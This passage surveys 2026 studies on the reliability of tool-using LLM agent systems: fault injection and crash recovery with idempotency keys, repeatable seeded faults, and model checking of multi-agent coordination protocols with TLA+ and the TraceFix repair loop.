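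Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a system that adds alerts, updates tickets and changes the status of cases. The tests reused 96 saved model responses, and a separate record showed what had happened to the alerts, tickets and cases. The full system used idempotency keys, kept a durable log of planned actions and, after a crash, checked with the target whether an action had taken effect. The table compares it with three simpler systems, which had identical results, and with a version that lacked this check.

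| System | Actions repeated after a crash or a duplicate request | Outcome unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each simpler system | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full system that doesn't ask the target | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

A test that counted only duplicates would have given the last two systems the same perfect score, although one of them never established whether its action had succeeded. Recovery slowed the full system, which handled 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. The full system also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when Xu made record saving fail. The system ran on one machine and the thousands of trials reused 24 cases, so the results show how these mechanisms behave but can't be used to estimate how often real systems fail.

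An injected fault may never take effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) removed a tool or changed its format partway through a task, but these faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials because they depended on the agent calling that tool. The paper excluded the remaining trials. Counting them as successes would have made the agents look more robust than they were. Xu could not confirm that replies had been lost or delayed in 500 trials on each platform, and later ran a new set that recorded each fault as it happened.

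Repeatable faults also make comparisons fairer. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from fixed random seeds and uses the same seeds for every method it tests, so no method looks better merely because it drew easier faults.

### Checking the coordination protocol

Model checking examines a simplified description of a system instead of running the system. The "model" is this description, not a language model. The developer writes down each participant's possible steps, and a program explores every order of those steps within set limits. If it finds an order that breaks an invariant, it prints that order as a counterexample.

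A small description of a system is often enough to find these faults. Khan used TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and found counterexamples for four kinds of fault with two agents, at most two shared items and at most four operations. The double-claim example in the table is about the same size.

In TraceFix, built by Xia and colleagues, a language model writes a coordination protocol for a team of agents, a checker searches it for faults, and the model uses each counterexample to repair it. On 48 tasks, 62.5% of the protocols passed at the first attempt and the rest needed at most four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million distinct states, yet every check took less than a minute.

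Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In one recurring pattern, a coordinator stopped after receiving a fixed number of messages. If a worker's tool had failed and the worker resent its result, the coordinator was no longer running to receive it. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately, which suggests that language models apply the standard rules for locks more reliably than they handle messages and retries.

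Xia and colleagues then ran 15 of the tasks with both the original and the repaired protocols. The share of runs that ended in deadlock, or with agents busy but making no progress, fell from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some runs still got stuck because the agents received the protocol as text in their prompts and could take its steps in the wrong order. The surrounding software blocked undeclared messages and locks but didn't enforce the order.

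A larger comparison on all 48 tasks tested stricter enforcement, in which a mediator handled every lock and message for the agents. These stalls occurred in 4.5% of runs with the mediator, against 8.8% with the looser checks. But only 44.7% of runs with the mediator met every objective, against 81.5% with the looser checks, because the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

The checker's guarantee applies only to the description of the protocol, and only within limits such as the number of messages that can wait in a queue. The harness may still implement the protocol incorrectly. A developer can look for such mistakes by replaying each counterexample on the real system, delaying replies so that the agents act in the order that once broke the invariant.
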